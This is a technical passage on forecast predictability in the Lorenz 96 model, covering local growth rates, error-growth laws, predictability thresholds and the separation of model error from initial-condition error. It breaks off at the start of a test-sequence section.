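To find out how predictable a particular day is, a forecaster needs a local growth rate. Over a time t, starting from a state X with a small error x(0), it is

r = (1/t) ln(|x(t)|/|x(0)|).

The growth rate depends on X, t and the direction of x(0). As t increases, it approaches λ₁ for almost every starting condition.

To compute it for every direction at once, take one time step of the linearized equation for each of the 40 errors that have a 1 at one site and 0 elsewhere. The results are the columns of a matrix M₁. Do the same at the next state along the trajectory to get M₂, and so on to Mₙ. For very short steps, each matrix is close to I + ΔtJ, where I is the identity matrix. The error at the end is

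x(t) = Mₙ … M₂M₁x(0),

with the latest matrix on the left, because the order of multiplication matters.

A library routine then gives the singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ s₄₀ of the product, which are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks errors in 40 perpendicular directions. The largest local growth rate is (1/t) ln s₁. If initial errors are equally likely in every direction, their root-mean-square size grows by the factor √((s₁² + … + s₄₀²)/40). This method works for intervals of a few time units. Over much longer intervals, the columns of the product become nearly parallel, and the program has to use the QR method instead.

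Lorenz's last paper on the subject, *A look at some details of the growth of initial uncertainties* (2005), uses a related measure for a cloud of possible states. It defines uncertainty as the root-mean-square distance of the states from their mean, and compares the uncertainty at the time of the observation with that at the time of the forecast on a logarithmic scale. For a small cloud that spreads equally in every direction, the ratio of the two values is the root-mean-square factor above.

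*Localized Lyapunov exponents and the prediction of predictability* (Ziehmann, Smith and Kurths, 2000) distinguishes two quantities that are both called "local Lyapunov exponents". The finite-time exponent, (1/t) ln s₁, is the growth rate of the fastest-growing small error over an interval t. The finite-sample exponent is the growth rate of an error that already points in the direction small errors turn toward in the long run. Averaged over the attractor, the finite-sample exponent equals λ₁ for any interval. The average finite-time exponent is generally higher than λ₁, because an error cannot grow by more over two days than the product of the largest growth factors for each day. It approaches λ₁ only as the interval lengthens, so averaging ln s₁ over one-day windows overestimates λ₁.

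Smith and colleagues calculated that a trajectory in the 1963 model spends about 13% of its time in regions where all small errors shrink. In the standard Lorenz 96 model, some small error can practically always grow. Suppose that an error x equals a at two neighbouring sites and zero elsewhere, and let X_j be the true value at the next site to the east. Multiplying the linearized equation at each site by the error there and summing over the ring shows that |x|² changes at the rate 2a²(X_j − 2). The error therefore grows at once whenever X_j exceeds 2. The values on the ring have a mean of 2.3 and a standard deviation of 3.6, so at least one practically always exceeds 2.

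Most directions are less favourable to growth. Smith and colleagues note that the initial growth rate, averaged over all directions, equals the average of the Jacobian's eigenvalues. In Lorenz 96 this is exactly −1 per time unit in every state. A random error therefore shrinks at first, by about 18% per day, until its growing part takes over. So an error curve that begins with random errors will lie below the line of slope λ₁, and a fit should leave out its first day or so.

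Maiocchi and colleagues mapped how stability varies over the attractor of the 20-site ring at F = 5. They searched for unstable periodic orbits, which are exactly repeating solutions that the chaotic trajectory approaches and then leaves. Each orbit has a fixed number of directions in which small errors grow, so it can indicate how stable the region around it is. They found 15,019 orbits, or about 300,000 counting rotated copies, and the number of growing directions varied between orbits. The trajectory moved slowly between regions of unusually high and unusually low instability. The more unstable regions had higher energy, which a forecaster can compute from the state alone.

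That result comes from a ring with weaker forcing and half the usual number of sites, and the search favoured some orbits over others. The collection of longer orbits was far from complete, and most of those found had low instability. The study still shows that predictability in Lorenz 96 depends on the state, so there are differences in predictability that a forecaster could try to detect in advance. A separate test is needed to find out how well energy predicts error growth in the standard 40-site ring at F = 8. One option is to plot the local growth rate over two days against the energy at the start.

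To be useful, a local rate also has to hold for errors of realistic size. Smith and colleagues tested this by starting a cloud of 256 states around each of 4,096 points on the attractor, with a radius just under 1% of the attractor's width. They compared the time each cloud took to double its average deviation with the doubling time of an infinitesimal error in the long-run direction. The correlation was 0.77 in the 1963 model and 0.41 in the Moore–Spiegel system. They concluded that how accurate observations must be for such local rates to be useful depends on the system and cannot be known in advance.

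### Common mistakes

Mistaking the Lyapunov time for the doubling time overstates the doubling time by 44%. At F = 8, the Lyapunov time is 3.0 days and the doubling time is 2.1 days. The base of the logarithm can cause similar confusion. Smith and colleagues use base-two logarithms, so their 1/λ₁ is the doubling time implied by the average growth rate. For the standard ring, this gives λ₁ = 2.38 per time unit, instead of 1.65 with natural logarithms. A paper that quotes a horizon in Lyapunov times should state which logarithm it used.

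If the initial error is too large, the measurement mixes exponential growth with the slowdown before saturation. Lorenz and Emanuel gave their simulated observations a random error of F/40, or 0.2 at F = 8. Such an error has fewer than five doublings to go before it reaches the saturation level of 5.1, and the later ones are slow. A doubling time fitted to the whole curve would be too long and would depend on where the fit stopped. Errors of different sizes can also grow at different rates when a model has several scales, so a growth rate measured with large errors may be correct but give no information about λ₁.

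Another drawback of random errors is that they usually push the state off the attractor, to places the model would never visit by itself. *A reexamination of methods for evaluating the predictability of the atmosphere* (1997) found that ignoring the model's climatology in this way can make doubling times too long or too short, and that overestimates are more likely in realistic models. The effect was modest in the simple systems the paper examined. In a twin experiment, the repeated rescaling removes most of the problem because the gap has time to settle into directions the model itself produces.

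It is harder to notice when two growth rates come from different kinds of average, because both studies may report a "doubling time". Weather researchers commonly measured the root-mean-square difference between two forecasts and expressed its growth as a doubling time (Lorenz, 1982). Lorenz and Emanuel instead derived their doubling time of 2.1 days from λ₁, an average of logarithms, and noted that it was close to the value in some large atmospheric models. If the large models' doubling times come from root-mean-square differences, the agreement is weaker than it looks, because the same method would probably give a doubling time shorter than 2.1 days for Lorenz 96.

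A study can avoid the ambiguity by saving the error size in every twin run at every lead time. Researchers can then calculate the geometric mean, the root-mean-square value and the median doubling time from the same data, and compare each with the matching figure from other studies.

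## Turning an error curve into a predictability horizon

A predictability horizon is the lead time at which the error reaches a stated threshold. It depends on that threshold, the initial error, the growth rate, and how growth slows as the error gets bigger. Below, E is the root-mean-square error per site, which is the size |x| divided by √N and can be compared directly with σ.

### From the first error to saturation

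Bednář, Raidl and Mikšovský (2014), in *Initial Error Growth and Predictability of Chaotic Low-dimensional Atmospheric Model*, measured the whole error curve on a ring of 36 sites at F = 8, 9 and 10. After a ten-year run to remove the transient, they ran 250 pairs of truth and forecast for 50 days each, starting each pair where the previous truth run ended. At each six-hour step they averaged the squared error over the sites, then took a geometric mean over the pairs. They did this for initial errors from 0.0001 to 1.

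At F = 8, the error that began at 0.0001 shrank for about 0.3 days, as other random errors did, and was back at its original size after half a day. It grew exponentially at the rate λ₁ from about day 6 to day 27, then more slowly until it stopped growing around day 49. The exponential stage ended when the error reached about 1, whatever the forcing and however small the initial error. An error that started at 0.2, the size of Lorenz and Emanuel's observation errors, never had an exponential stage.

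The saturation level follows from the variance of a difference. Let X be the truth at one site and X′ the forecast. If the forecaster has the right equations, both vary about the same mean with the same variance σ², so

mean of (X′ − X)² = σ² + σ² − 2 cov(X′, X).

At long lead times the forecast is unrelated to the truth, so their covariance is zero and the mean squared error is 2σ². The root-mean-square error is therefore E∞ = σ√2. With σ = 3.6 at F = 8, this gives 5.1, the value that Lorenz and Emanuel report.

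If the forecasting model has a different climatology, with standard deviation σ′ and a mean that is off by d, the same calculation gives E∞² = σ² + σ′² + d². Lorenz (1982), in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, found this effect in ECMWF forecasts. Their mean differed from that of the analyses (the centre's best estimates of the actual weather), so at long range the forecasts differed less from each other than from the analyses.

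Always predicting the climatological mean gives an error of σ, or 3.6, which is 71% of the saturation level. Once a forecast's error passes 3.6, the mean is the more accurate guess.

### Growth laws

A formula for the curve is useful when the forecasts end before their error reaches the threshold. Lorenz faced this problem because ECMWF's forecasts stopped at ten days. For 100 days from December 1980, he compared forecasts of different ages for the same date. He then plotted the amount by which the differences grew in one day against their average size during that day. The points lay close to a parabola, which corresponds to the quadratic law

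dE/dt = aE(1 − E/E∞),

with the solution

E(t) = E∞ / [1 + (E∞/E₀ − 1)e^{−at}],

where E₀ is the initial error. While E is small, the bracket in the first formula is close to 1 and the error grows exponentially at the rate a, so a should equal λ₁. Growth is fastest at half of saturation. The fitted parabola gave a doubling time of 2.4 days for small errors.

Under this law the ratio E/(E∞ − E) grows exponentially until saturation, so the doubling time of small errors can be estimated from large ones. The ratio doubles as the error rises from a third of saturation to a half, and again as it rises to two thirds. Lorenz's differences took about five days to go from one third to two thirds, which implies a doubling time of 2.5 days. Magnusson (2026), in *Perspective Paper on Lorenz (1982)*, applies this method to recent ECMWF forecasts and uses the law to discuss forecasts made by machine learning.

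Lorenz had proposed the law in 1969. The main nonlinear terms in the equations of the atmosphere are products of two variables, so he assumed that the slowdown in error growth would be quadratic too. He could not prove it, and the Lorenz 96 model shows that quadratic terms do not automatically lead to a quadratic slowdown. Multiplying the error equation at each site by the error x_j and summing around the ring gives a contribution of Σx_{j−1}x_jx_{j+1} − Σx_{j−2}x_{j−1}x_j from the term that contains a product of two errors. This contribution is zero for the same reason that transport conserves energy. The term therefore ends the exponential stage without directly removing any error. It moves error from site to site, and so away from the patterns that grow fastest, but the algebra does not imply that this should produce a parabola.

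Bednář and colleagues therefore tested the quadratic law against three alternatives. Like Lorenz, they calculated the growth of the average error over each time step and fitted each formula to the result. The table gives the typical misfit at F = 8, as a percentage of the average growth.

| Law | dE/dt | Growth is fastest at | Misfit, E₀ = 0.01 | Misfit, E₀ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | aE(1 − E/E∞) | 50% of saturation | 16% | 47% |
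| Cubic | aE(1 − (E/E∞)²) | 58% | 21% | 53% |
| Quartic | aE(1 − (E/E∞)³) | 63% | 28% | 60% |
| Logarithmic | −aE ln(E/E∞) | 37% | 22% | 39% |

The quadratic law fitted best for initial errors up to 0.1, and the logarithmic law fitted best at 0.6 and 1. The cubic and quartic laws never fitted best. When Bednář and colleagues set a to λ₁ and E∞ to the measured saturation level instead of fitting them, the best fit switched from the quadratic to the logarithmic law at a larger initial error, about 1. An error of that size is about half the average value of the model's variables. No law fitted well for large initial errors, and even the best was off by 39% at an initial error of 1.

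The logarithmic law has the solution E(t) = E∞(E₀/E∞)^{e^{−at}}. It fails for small errors because its relative growth rate, −a ln(E/E∞), keeps rising as the error shrinks, so it has no exponential stage. With a = λ₁ and E∞ = 5.1, an error of 0.01 would grow at more than six times the rate λ₁. Using these theoretical values raised the law's misfit from 20% to 97% for an initial error of 0.0001.

Bednář, Raidl and Mikšovský (2021), in *Recalculation of error growth models' parameters for the ECMWF forecast system*, later compared these two laws with a general one,

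dE/dt = (a/p)E[1 − (E/E∞)^p],

which becomes the quadratic law at p = 1 and approaches the logarithmic law as p falls to zero. They used a smoother version of the Lorenz 96 model, with 90 sites, F = 15 and initial errors of 0.3 to 0.8. The best value of p depended on how they averaged the 400 forecasts. Geometric means gave 0.7 to 0.9, close to the quadratic law, while root-mean-square averages gave only 0.3 to 0.4. Some of the disagreement over growth laws may therefore come from the averaging.

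The 2021 study rejected the logarithmic law as not good enough. But in the 2014 test, the fitted logarithmic law did better than the quadratic one at an initial error of 0.6, which is within the later study's range. The 2021 results also show that a fitted value of a cannot replace a direct measurement of λ₁, since the quadratic law gave growth rates above 0.4 per day in a model whose true λ₁ was 0.35.

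### A worked example

Solving the quadratic law for time gives the horizon for any threshold E_c:

t = (1/λ₁) ln[ (E₀⁻¹E∞ − 1) × E_c/(E∞ − E_c) ].

Take the standard ring, with λ₁ = 1.65 per time unit and E∞ = 5.1, and set the threshold at half of saturation, 2.55. The last factor is then 1, and an initial error of 0.2 gives

t = ln(5.1/0.2 − 1)/1.65 = ln(24.5)/1.65 = 1.94 units, or 9.7 days.

An initial error of 0.01 gives a horizon of ln(509)/1.65 = 3.78 units, or 18.9 days, which is roughly double the horizon for an initial error 20 times larger.

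Halving a small initial error extends the horizon by one doubling time, (ln 2)/1.65 = 0.42 units, or 2.1 days. Reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.005 extends the horizon from 18.9 to 21.0 days, and halving it again to 0.0025 extends it to 23.1. Halving a large initial error extends the horizon slightly more, by about 2.4 days when the error goes from 1 to 0.5, because the larger error is already partly saturated and grows more slowly.

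Measurements by Bednář and colleagues agree with this. At F = 8, initial errors of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 kept growing for 28, 35, 42 and 49 days, so each tenfold reduction in the initial error added seven days. The formula also gives seven days, from (ln 10)/0.33. At F = 10, where errors grow faster, each tenfold reduction added only five days.

The choice of error-growth law can matter more than the quality of the observations. With the same λ₁ and saturation level, an initial error of 0.2 reaches half of saturation in 4.7 days under the logarithmic law instead of 9.7. When the forecasts run long enough, it is safer to read the horizon directly off a measured curve and use the formula only for extrapolation.

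### Choosing a threshold

Weather researchers have often set the horizon at the time when error reaches a given fraction of its saturation level. Buizza (2010), in *Horizontal resolution impact on short- and long-range forecast error*, recounts that Dalcher and Kalnay introduced the 50% and 95% levels in 1987 because they thought the doubling time was a poor measure of predictability. In 1995 Savijärvi added 71%, the error level of a forecast that always predicts the climatological mean. Li, Feng and Ding (2017), in *Attractor radius and global attractor radius*, instead derive the limit from statistical properties of the attractor, which do not change from one forecast to another.

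Forecasting centres also use the anomaly correlation, which is the correlation between the forecast and true departures from the climatological mean (anomalies). By convention, a forecast stops being useful when this score falls to 0.6. If the forecasts vary as much as the truth, the variance formula above gives an error of E = σ√(2(1 − ρ)) for a correlation ρ, so a correlation of 0.6 corresponds to 0.89σ, or 3.2 on the standard ring. The conversion fails when predictions are too smooth, because their error can be small even though their anomalies are too weak.

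Machine-learning papers mostly report a valid prediction time, the longest lead time up to which the forecast error, divided by σ, stays below a threshold. Authors usually multiply it by λ₁ to express it in Lyapunov times. The threshold varies between papers. It is 0.3 in *Watch your neighbors* (2026), 0.5 in *Machine-Precision Prediction of Low-Dimensional Chaotic Systems from Noise-Free Data* (Schötz and Boers, 2025), and 1 in *Incorporating Coupling Knowledge into Echo State Networks for Learning Spatiotemporally Chaotic Dynamics* (2025).

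The next table applies all these thresholds to the curve from the worked example.

| Threshold | Error | Horizon from E₀ = 0.2 | In Lyapunov times | Horizon from E₀ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3σ | 1.08 | 5.7 days | 1.9 | 14.9 days |
| 25% of saturation | 1.28 | 6.4 days | 2.1 | 15.6 days |
| 0.5σ | 1.80 | 7.9 days | 2.6 | 17.0 days |
| 50% of saturation | 2.55 | 9.7 days | 3.2 | 18.9 days |
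| Anomaly correlation 0.6 | 3.22 | 11.3 days | 3.7 | 20.5 days |
| 1.0σ (71% of saturation) | 3.60 | 12.3 days | 4.1 | 21.5 days |
| 95% of saturation | 4.85 | 18.6 days | 6.1 | 27.8 days |

The same forecasts, with the same initial error of 0.2, have a horizon of less than six days or more than 18, depending on how the horizon is defined. Two papers reporting a "valid prediction time" could differ by a factor of two because one sets the error threshold at 0.3σ and the other at 1.0σ, even if their forecasts are equally skilful.

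Schötz and Boers give a rule for converting between thresholds. Because the error grows by a factor of e in each Lyapunov time, moving the threshold from ε₁ to ε₂ should change the valid prediction time by ln(ε₂/ε₁) Lyapunov times. They describe the rule as a rough approximation. It ignores the slowdown in error growth before saturation, so it is most reliable when both thresholds are small. Between 0.3σ and 1.0σ, it gives a difference of 1.2 Lyapunov times, whereas the quadratic curve gives 2.2.

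A high threshold also makes the horizon harder to measure, because the error curve is nearly flat near saturation. Under the quadratic law with λ₁ = 1.65, misjudging the error by 1% of saturation moves the 50% horizon by about 0.12 days and the 95% horizon by more than 0.6 days.

The choice of threshold can change which of two forecasters looks better. Buizza ran ECMWF's model at several grid spacings over one winter and compared the forecasts with those of a finer version of the same model. With a spacing of about 210 km, forecast errors reached 25%, 50%, 71% and 95% of saturation after 3.4, 6.7, 9.9 and 18.1 days. With a spacing of 50 km, they took 4.2, 7.2, 9.9 and 16.4 days. The 50 km forecasts therefore look better at the two lower thresholds, equal at 71%, and worse at 95%. The reversal at 95% is probably not real, because the forecasts ran for only 15 days and both 95% figures are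 extrapolated from a fitted growth law. Buizza treats similar reversals at long range as a sign of that law's limitations.

*Position* (2026), a paper on modelling time series, says that authors choose the threshold subjectively and urges great care with any evaluation based on valid prediction time. It considers one Lyapunov time a desirable result, and notes that reports of more than ten Lyapunov times come from models trained and tested on noise-free data.

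Noise matters so much because, during exponential growth, a horizon in Lyapunov times is roughly the natural logarithm of the ratio of the threshold to the initial error. A very long horizon therefore mostly reflects a very precise starting state. Schötz and Boers tested this on Lorenz's three-variable 1963 model by giving a standard solver the exact equations and a starting state rounded to double precision, a relative error of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. Its valid prediction time at a threshold of 0.5 averaged 34.7 Lyapunov times, close to the 35.5 given by ln(0.5/(2 × 10⁻¹⁶)).

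### Making two horizons comparable

A report of a predictability horizon should include the size of the initial error and its source. An error of 0.2 from random noise will shrink before it grows, while an error of the same size left over from an earlier forecast already lies along directions in which errors grow, so the two can produce different horizons.

The norm, which combines the errors at all sites into one number, is just as important. If 0.2 were the total size |x| on a ring of 40 sites, the error per site would be 0.032, and the half-saturation horizon would be 15.4 days instead of 9.7. The 2014 study by Bednář and colleagues labels its initial errors with the symbol for total size, but its curves start from those values as errors per site, so readers can easily confuse the two.

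Papers don't all divide the error by σ, so their thresholds are not directly comparable. *Using Data Assimilation to Train a Hybrid Forecast System* (2021) uses a threshold of 0.9 and divides by the root-mean-square size of the true state, including its mean. On the standard ring, the mean of X² is Fm = 18.4, so this divisor would be 4.3 and the threshold would be 3.9, or 1.07σ. The formula printed in *Watch your neighbors* squares the norm, which is probably a misprint. If the formula were taken literally on 40 sites, its threshold of 0.3 would mean an error of 0.22σ, and the horizon in the table above would be more than a day shorter.

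Horizons given in Lyapunov times also need converting to time units. Schötz and Boers estimated λ₁ for small Lorenz 96 rings at F = 8 and found 0.467 with five sites and 1.592 with eight. Five Lyapunov times are therefore 10.7 time units on the five-site ring and 3.1 on the eight-site ring. Readers can check the conversion if a paper also gives λ₁ and the horizon in time units.

A reported horizon also depends on how many starting states it covers and which runs the author chose. Schötz and Boers show one forecast of the 1963 model that lasted 42.6 Lyapunov times, but describe it as an outlier because 90% of the runs in that setting fell between 33.0 and 39.0. They report averages over 100 runs. The hybrid forecasting study gives box plots of 50 or 100 runs, since the valid time varies considerably with the starting point on the attractor. Reporting only the best settings can mislead in the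 same way, because it reveals little about a typical run. *Manifold-adapted radial basis functions for reduced-order modelling of chaotic flows* (2026), which tests forecasters on the 40-site ring at F = 8 and F = 10, gives each competing method's valid prediction time for both the median and the best of its settings.

A study can average the errors and then find where the average curve crosses the threshold, or find each forecast's crossing time and then average the times. *Watch your neighbors* reports both an error curve averaged over trajectories and a valid prediction time for each trajectory. Suppose that two forecasts follow the quadratic law with λ₁ = 1.65, but one reaches half of saturation on day 6 and the other on day 14. The average crossing time is 10 days. The root-mean-square error crosses the same threshold after 8.5 days, because the larger error dominates it. The geometric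 mean of the two errors crosses after 11.3 days, because the smaller error pulls it down.

The root-mean-square curve suits a user for whom large errors are especially harmful, and the crossing times suit one who needs to know how long a forecast usually lasts. None of the three averages gives the horizon of a particular forecast, which is why Ziehmann-Schlumbohm and colleagues urged researchers to identify the starting states from which forecasts last longer or shorter than average. In the example, a user would want warning of the breakdown on day 6, when that forecast's error passed the threshold. Researchers who record the breakdown time of every forecast can report the median and the range, and can later check whether the forecaster's own uncertainty was higher before the early breakdowns.

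## Separating the forecaster's faults from chaos

A forecast can break down early because a small error in its starting state grew unusually fast, or because the forecasting model was wrong. More precise observations help in the first case and a better model helps in the second, but a single error curve rarely shows which one the forecaster needs.

### Error from a perfect start

Suppose that the forecaster's equations are dX/dt = G(X), and let X̃ be the true state. Orrell, Smith and colleagues (2001), in *Model error in weather forecasting*, define the tendency error as the rate of change that the model calculates at the true state, minus the rate at which the true state actually changes:

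g = G(X̃) − dX̃/dt.

While the forecast error x is small, it obeys

dx/dt ≈ J(X̃)x + g,

where J is the Jacobian. The term J(X̃)x is the growth of an existing error, so it is zero when the forecast starts perfectly. The tendency error is not, so the forecast leaves the truth at once, and its error at first grows in proportion to time.

The drift, ∫g dt, is the tendency error added up along the true trajectory. For a short forecast with a perfect start, the forecast error is roughly equal to the drift. In Lorenz and Emanuel's experiment, a forecast forcing 5% too low made the tendency error −0.4 at every site, so the drift reached a magnitude of 0.08 per site after one day. Chaos does not amplify this error at first, because the transport terms cancel in the sum over the ring when the error is the same at every site, and damping shrinks it. The error can grow only after transport has turned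 part of it into a pattern that varies from site to site.

### A source term in the growth law

The quadratic law from the previous section has no growth at E = 0, so it cannot describe a wrong model. Adding a source term s, the rate at which model error creates new error, gives

dE/dt = (aE + s)(1 − E/E∞).

In 1978, Leith proposed a law for the error variance with a source term but no saturation. According to Bednář and colleagues, Dalcher and Kalnay added model error to the quadratic law in 1987, and Savijärvi gave the law its present form in 1995.

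While E is small, the law is nearly a straight line, dE/dt ≈ s + (a − s/E∞)E. Plotting the error's growth rate over each time step against its average size during that step separates the two causes. The line meets the vertical axis at s, and its slope is slightly less than a. With a correct model, it passes through the origin. On a logarithmic plot of error against time, the slope is about a + s/E, so model error makes the curve steepest at the beginning. Once E exceeds s/a, chaos adds more error than the model does.

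Solving the law for time gives the horizon for a threshold E_c:

t = [1/(a + s/E∞)] ln[ (aE_c + s)(E∞ − E₀) / ((aE₀ + s)(E∞ − E_c)) ].

The table applies this to the standard ring, with a = 1.65, E∞ = 5.1 and a threshold of half the saturation level. The last column uses s = 0.4, the tendency error in Lorenz and Emanuel's experiment.

| Initial error | Horizon with the right model | Horizon with forcing 5% too low |
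|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9.7 days | 7.2 days |
| 0.01 | 18.9 days | 9.0 days |
| 0 | no limit | 9.1 days |

Reducing the initial error from 0.2 to 0.01 extends the horizon by more than nine days with the right model, but by less than two with the wrong one. The two causes also do not contribute fixed shares. From a horizon of 7.2 days, correcting only the model gains 2.5 days and correcting only the starting state gains 1.9, while correcting both removes the limit. The law probably overstates the damage here because it amplifies the drift from the start, whereas an error that is equal at all sites shrinks at first.

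For a rough check, we can use Lorenz and Emanuel's results. At land sites far from the unobserved ocean, the error grew from 0.2 to 1.0 in about four days, which they attributed to a doubling time slightly below two days. The law gives 5.4 days for the same growth without the source term and 3.5 days with it. Model error could therefore explain why the error grew faster than λ₁ implies, but root-mean-square errors can also do so when the model is perfect.

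Fitting a and s to the same curve is risky because a fit that overestimates one tends to underestimate the other (Bednář and Kantz, 2024, *Analysis of model error in forecast errors*). Measuring a with a twin experiment and fitting only s is safer. Random errors in the starting state also shrink at first, which can hide the source term in the part of the curve where it should be clearest.

### Building a wrong model on purpose

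Lowering the forcing by 5% is the simplest way to create model error, but the resulting tendency error is constant, whereas errors from missing processes fluctuate with the weather. To imitate these, Orrell and colleagues ran an experiment in which the truth was a two-scale Lorenz 96 system with eight large variables, 32 small ones and F = 10. Their forecast model had only the eight large variables and replaced the effect of the small ones with a constant, which lowered the forcing to 9.62. An improved version replaced the constant with a linear function of each large variable. Some parameterizations also add random terms to represent fluctuations that a fixed formula misses.

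Another method adds random forcing to the simulated true system but not to the forecast model. Bednář and colleagues instead ran the forecast model on a coarser ring, with 30 to 150 sites compared with 360 in the true system. The choice of method matters because a constant error in the model's tendency (its rate of change) accumulates in proportion to time, while fluctuating errors partly cancel.

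### How the error measure can hide a bad model

Orrell (2002), in *Role of the metric in forecast error growth*, tried to reconcile two results about the ECMWF model. One concerned the 500 hPa height, the altitude at which air pressure falls to about half its sea-level value, which is a common measure of forecast quality. Simmons, Mureau and Petroliagis had found in 1995 that differences between forecasts of this height doubled in 1.5 days or less, which implies that most forecast error comes from chaos.

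The other result is for error measured in total energy, which combines errors in wind and temperature at all levels. Orrell and colleagues started short forecasts from successive analyses and added their errors as vectors to estimate the drift. The drift closely matched the error of a single long forecast for three days, which suggests that the model caused most of the error. The short-range errors on consecutive days were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine of 0.081, so they partly cancelled. Their sum grew roughly as the square root of time, reaching about 1.8 times the one-day drift after three days.

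Orrell used an eight-site Lorenz 96 ring to show how both results could arise from the same bad model. The true forcing was 10 everywhere, but the forecaster used 10 at site 1 and 12 at the other seven. The error over all sites grew in proportion to time from the start, as model error should. The error at site 1 was flat at first and then rose almost exponentially, because errors from the other sites were reaching it. Fitting Leith's law to site 1 gave a small source term and a doubling time of 0.082 time units, compared with an actual doubling time of about 0.27 over all sites. An observer of site 1 alone would therefore have blamed chaos for an error caused by the wrong forcing.

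Orrell calls this a 3.3-fold error in the doubling time. However, Leith's law describes the error variance, which doubles in half the time the root-mean-square error takes. Orrell does not say whether 0.082 is the doubling time of the variance. If it is, the root-mean-square error doubles in 0.16, and the discrepancy is only about 1.6-fold.

A two-scale experiment with settings chosen to resemble weather forecasts gave a similar result. The true system had random forcing, stronger in the small variables, that the forecasting model lacked. Orrell compared pairs of forecasts started a day apart, a method Lorenz had used with ECMWF forecasts. The differences doubled in slightly less than two days in the large variables and in more than three days in the small ones. Perturbing only the large variables produced almost no growth in them, so the fast growth came from errors in the small variables.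 After a day, model error had made the errors in the small variables large, while those in the large variables were still small. Forecasts started a day apart therefore began with much more error than was visible in the large variables.

Random perturbations and forecasts started a day apart both gave a doubling time of slightly over three days in the small variables, so Orrell took this as the model's real growth rate. At that rate, observation errors of 0.5 in the small variables would grow to only 1.6 after five days, while the total error was 12.8.

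Orrell then found that initial errors in the ECMWF model, measured in total energy, doubled about every three days. An error would grow about tenfold in ten days at this rate, but about a hundredfold if it doubled every 1.5 days. Orrell inferred that the ECMWF model had high model error and relatively slow chaotic growth, though he called the total-energy result preliminary and asked for further tests.

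### The case for chaos

The short doubling times are still the main evidence for the opposing view. Lorenz and Emanuel considered the ring's doubling time of 1.5 days at F = 10 compatible with the 1995 study. If Orrell's estimate of three days for the ECMWF model is right, that model was less chaotic than even the standard ring, which has a doubling time of 2.1 days at F = 8.

Small-scale errors also grow and saturate faster than large-scale ones, which could flatten an error curve without any model error. Orrell thought this explanation unlikely because the square-root shape would then be a coincidence, and because the drift should then depend on whether the calculation added up 6-hour or 24-hour forecasts, which it did not. These are good arguments about the model of 1999 and 2000, but they do not show how much model error later versions have.

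Bednář and Kantz estimated how model error changed over time from 25 years of ECMWF forecasts of the 500 hPa height. They fixed a at 0.35 per day, which corresponds to a doubling time of two days, and fitted the source term to the differences between forecasts and analyses. The source term fell about 40%, from 5.6 metres per day in 1987 to 3.4 in 2011, while the initial error fell from about 16 metres to 6. Multiplying the initial errors by 0.35 gives an initial growth from chaos of 5.6 metres per day in 1987, equal to the source term, and 2.1 in 2011, well below it. Model error therefore appears to have become relatively more important at the start of a forecast, even though it had fallen.

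But the source term probably overstates model error. Bednář and Kantz also fitted the law to differences between two forecasts by the same model, which should contain only the growth of initial errors, and still found a source term of about 2.8 metres per day. They attribute it to fast growth at small scales. The gap between the two source terms in 2011 is only 0.6 metres per day, so model error seems to play a smaller role than the 3.4 alone suggests. Orrell's objection that the 500 hPa height misses errors elsewhere also applies, since the analysis uses that measure.

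### Whether to leave the small scales out

Leaving small-scale weather out of a forecasting model makes the model less chaotic, but can make its forecasts worse. Bednář and Kantz tested this with smoother versions of Lorenz 96 that Lorenz introduced in 2005, using 360 sites and F = 15. The true system had two or three scales. A simple forecaster modelled only the largest, and replaced the effect of the smaller ones with its average, which was close to zero. Even with perfect initial conditions, its error reached each threshold much sooner than that of a forecaster with the complete model and almost perfect initial conditions.

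| Threshold (share of saturation) | Two-scale truth, complete model | Two-scale truth, largest scale only | Three-scale truth, complete model | Three-scale truth, largest scale only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13 days | 4 days | 7 days | 1 day |
| 50% | 19 days | 6 days | 12 days | 2 days |
| 71% | 24 days | 9 days | 18 days | 4 days |
| 95% | 37 days | 16 days | 34 days | 8 days |

Adding realistic initial errors narrowed the gap but did not close it. With a two-scale truth and an initial error of 0.1, the complete model's error reached 25% of saturation after nine days, and the simple model's did so after four. Leaving out the small scales therefore harmed the forecast more than the extra chaos from modelling them did.

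Bednář and Kantz propose that each step of a wrong model creates a small displacement from the truth, which then behaves like a new initial error. The displacement grows exponentially, but only after a delay, because it does not at first point in a fast-growing direction. A long forecast thus contains many such errors of different ages. Successive displacements are only weakly correlated because the scales missing from the model fluctuate quickly, so their sum, the drift, grows more slowly than linearly with time. The total error still overtakes the drift as the older displacements grow.

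The sum of these growing displacements reproduced the early error curves well, but the agreement is not strong evidence because Bednář and Kantz chose the delay, between 12 and 22 hours, to fit the curves. They also used growth rates of 0.27 per day for one truth and 0.38 for the other, although both cases used the same forecasting model, whose λ₁ was about 0.33.

The simple forecaster also used a very crude parameterization. A formula that responds to the large-scale state might recover part of the lost lead time, as a linear one did in Orrell and colleagues' experiments. Bednář and Kantz argue that high-resolution models should also be better for real weather, which is plausible, but this comparison doesn't test it. In *A review report for the manuscript*, a referee warned that the results might depend on the parameters and on which of Lorenz's two-scale models the study used. The referee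 added that initial and model errors are hard to separate because changing a model's equations also changes how fast initial errors grow.

### When the cause depends on the state

Averages can hide differences between individual forecasts. Li, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Application of Backward Nonlinear Local Lyapunov Exponent Method*, measured how far ahead a forecaster could predict particular states in Lorenz's three-variable 1963 model, not Lorenz 96. Their method works backwards from a chosen state, such as an extreme event. They start many forecasts, with small random errors, from an earlier state on the same trajectory and find when the average error saturates. If it saturates before the trajectory reaches the chosen state, they try a later starting point. The longest useful lead time is the one for which the error saturates just as the trajectory reaches the chosen state.

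Li and colleagues compared initial-condition error with model error, using 10,000 random errors for each of 2,000 consecutive states. To measure initial-condition error, they perturbed the three variables at the start and kept the model perfect. To measure model error, they kept the starting values exact and perturbed the model's three parameters. With errors of size 0.01, model error shortened the lead time more for 1,339 states, and initial-condition error did so for 661. Which kind of error shortened it more depended on the size of the errors as well as on the state.

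For most of the states where model error did more harm, the difference in lead time was small, though it reached nearly three time units for a few. The 1,339 states came first in the sequence and the 661 followed, so the counts describe two stretches of one trajectory, not 2,000 independent cases. An error of 0.01 in a variable is also not equivalent to an error of 0.01 in a parameter. Still, the study shows that the main cause of a forecaster's failure can be its model on one day and its starting state on another.

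### A test sequence

In a simulation, where the true state is available, these steps can attribute a forecast failure to one cause or the other:

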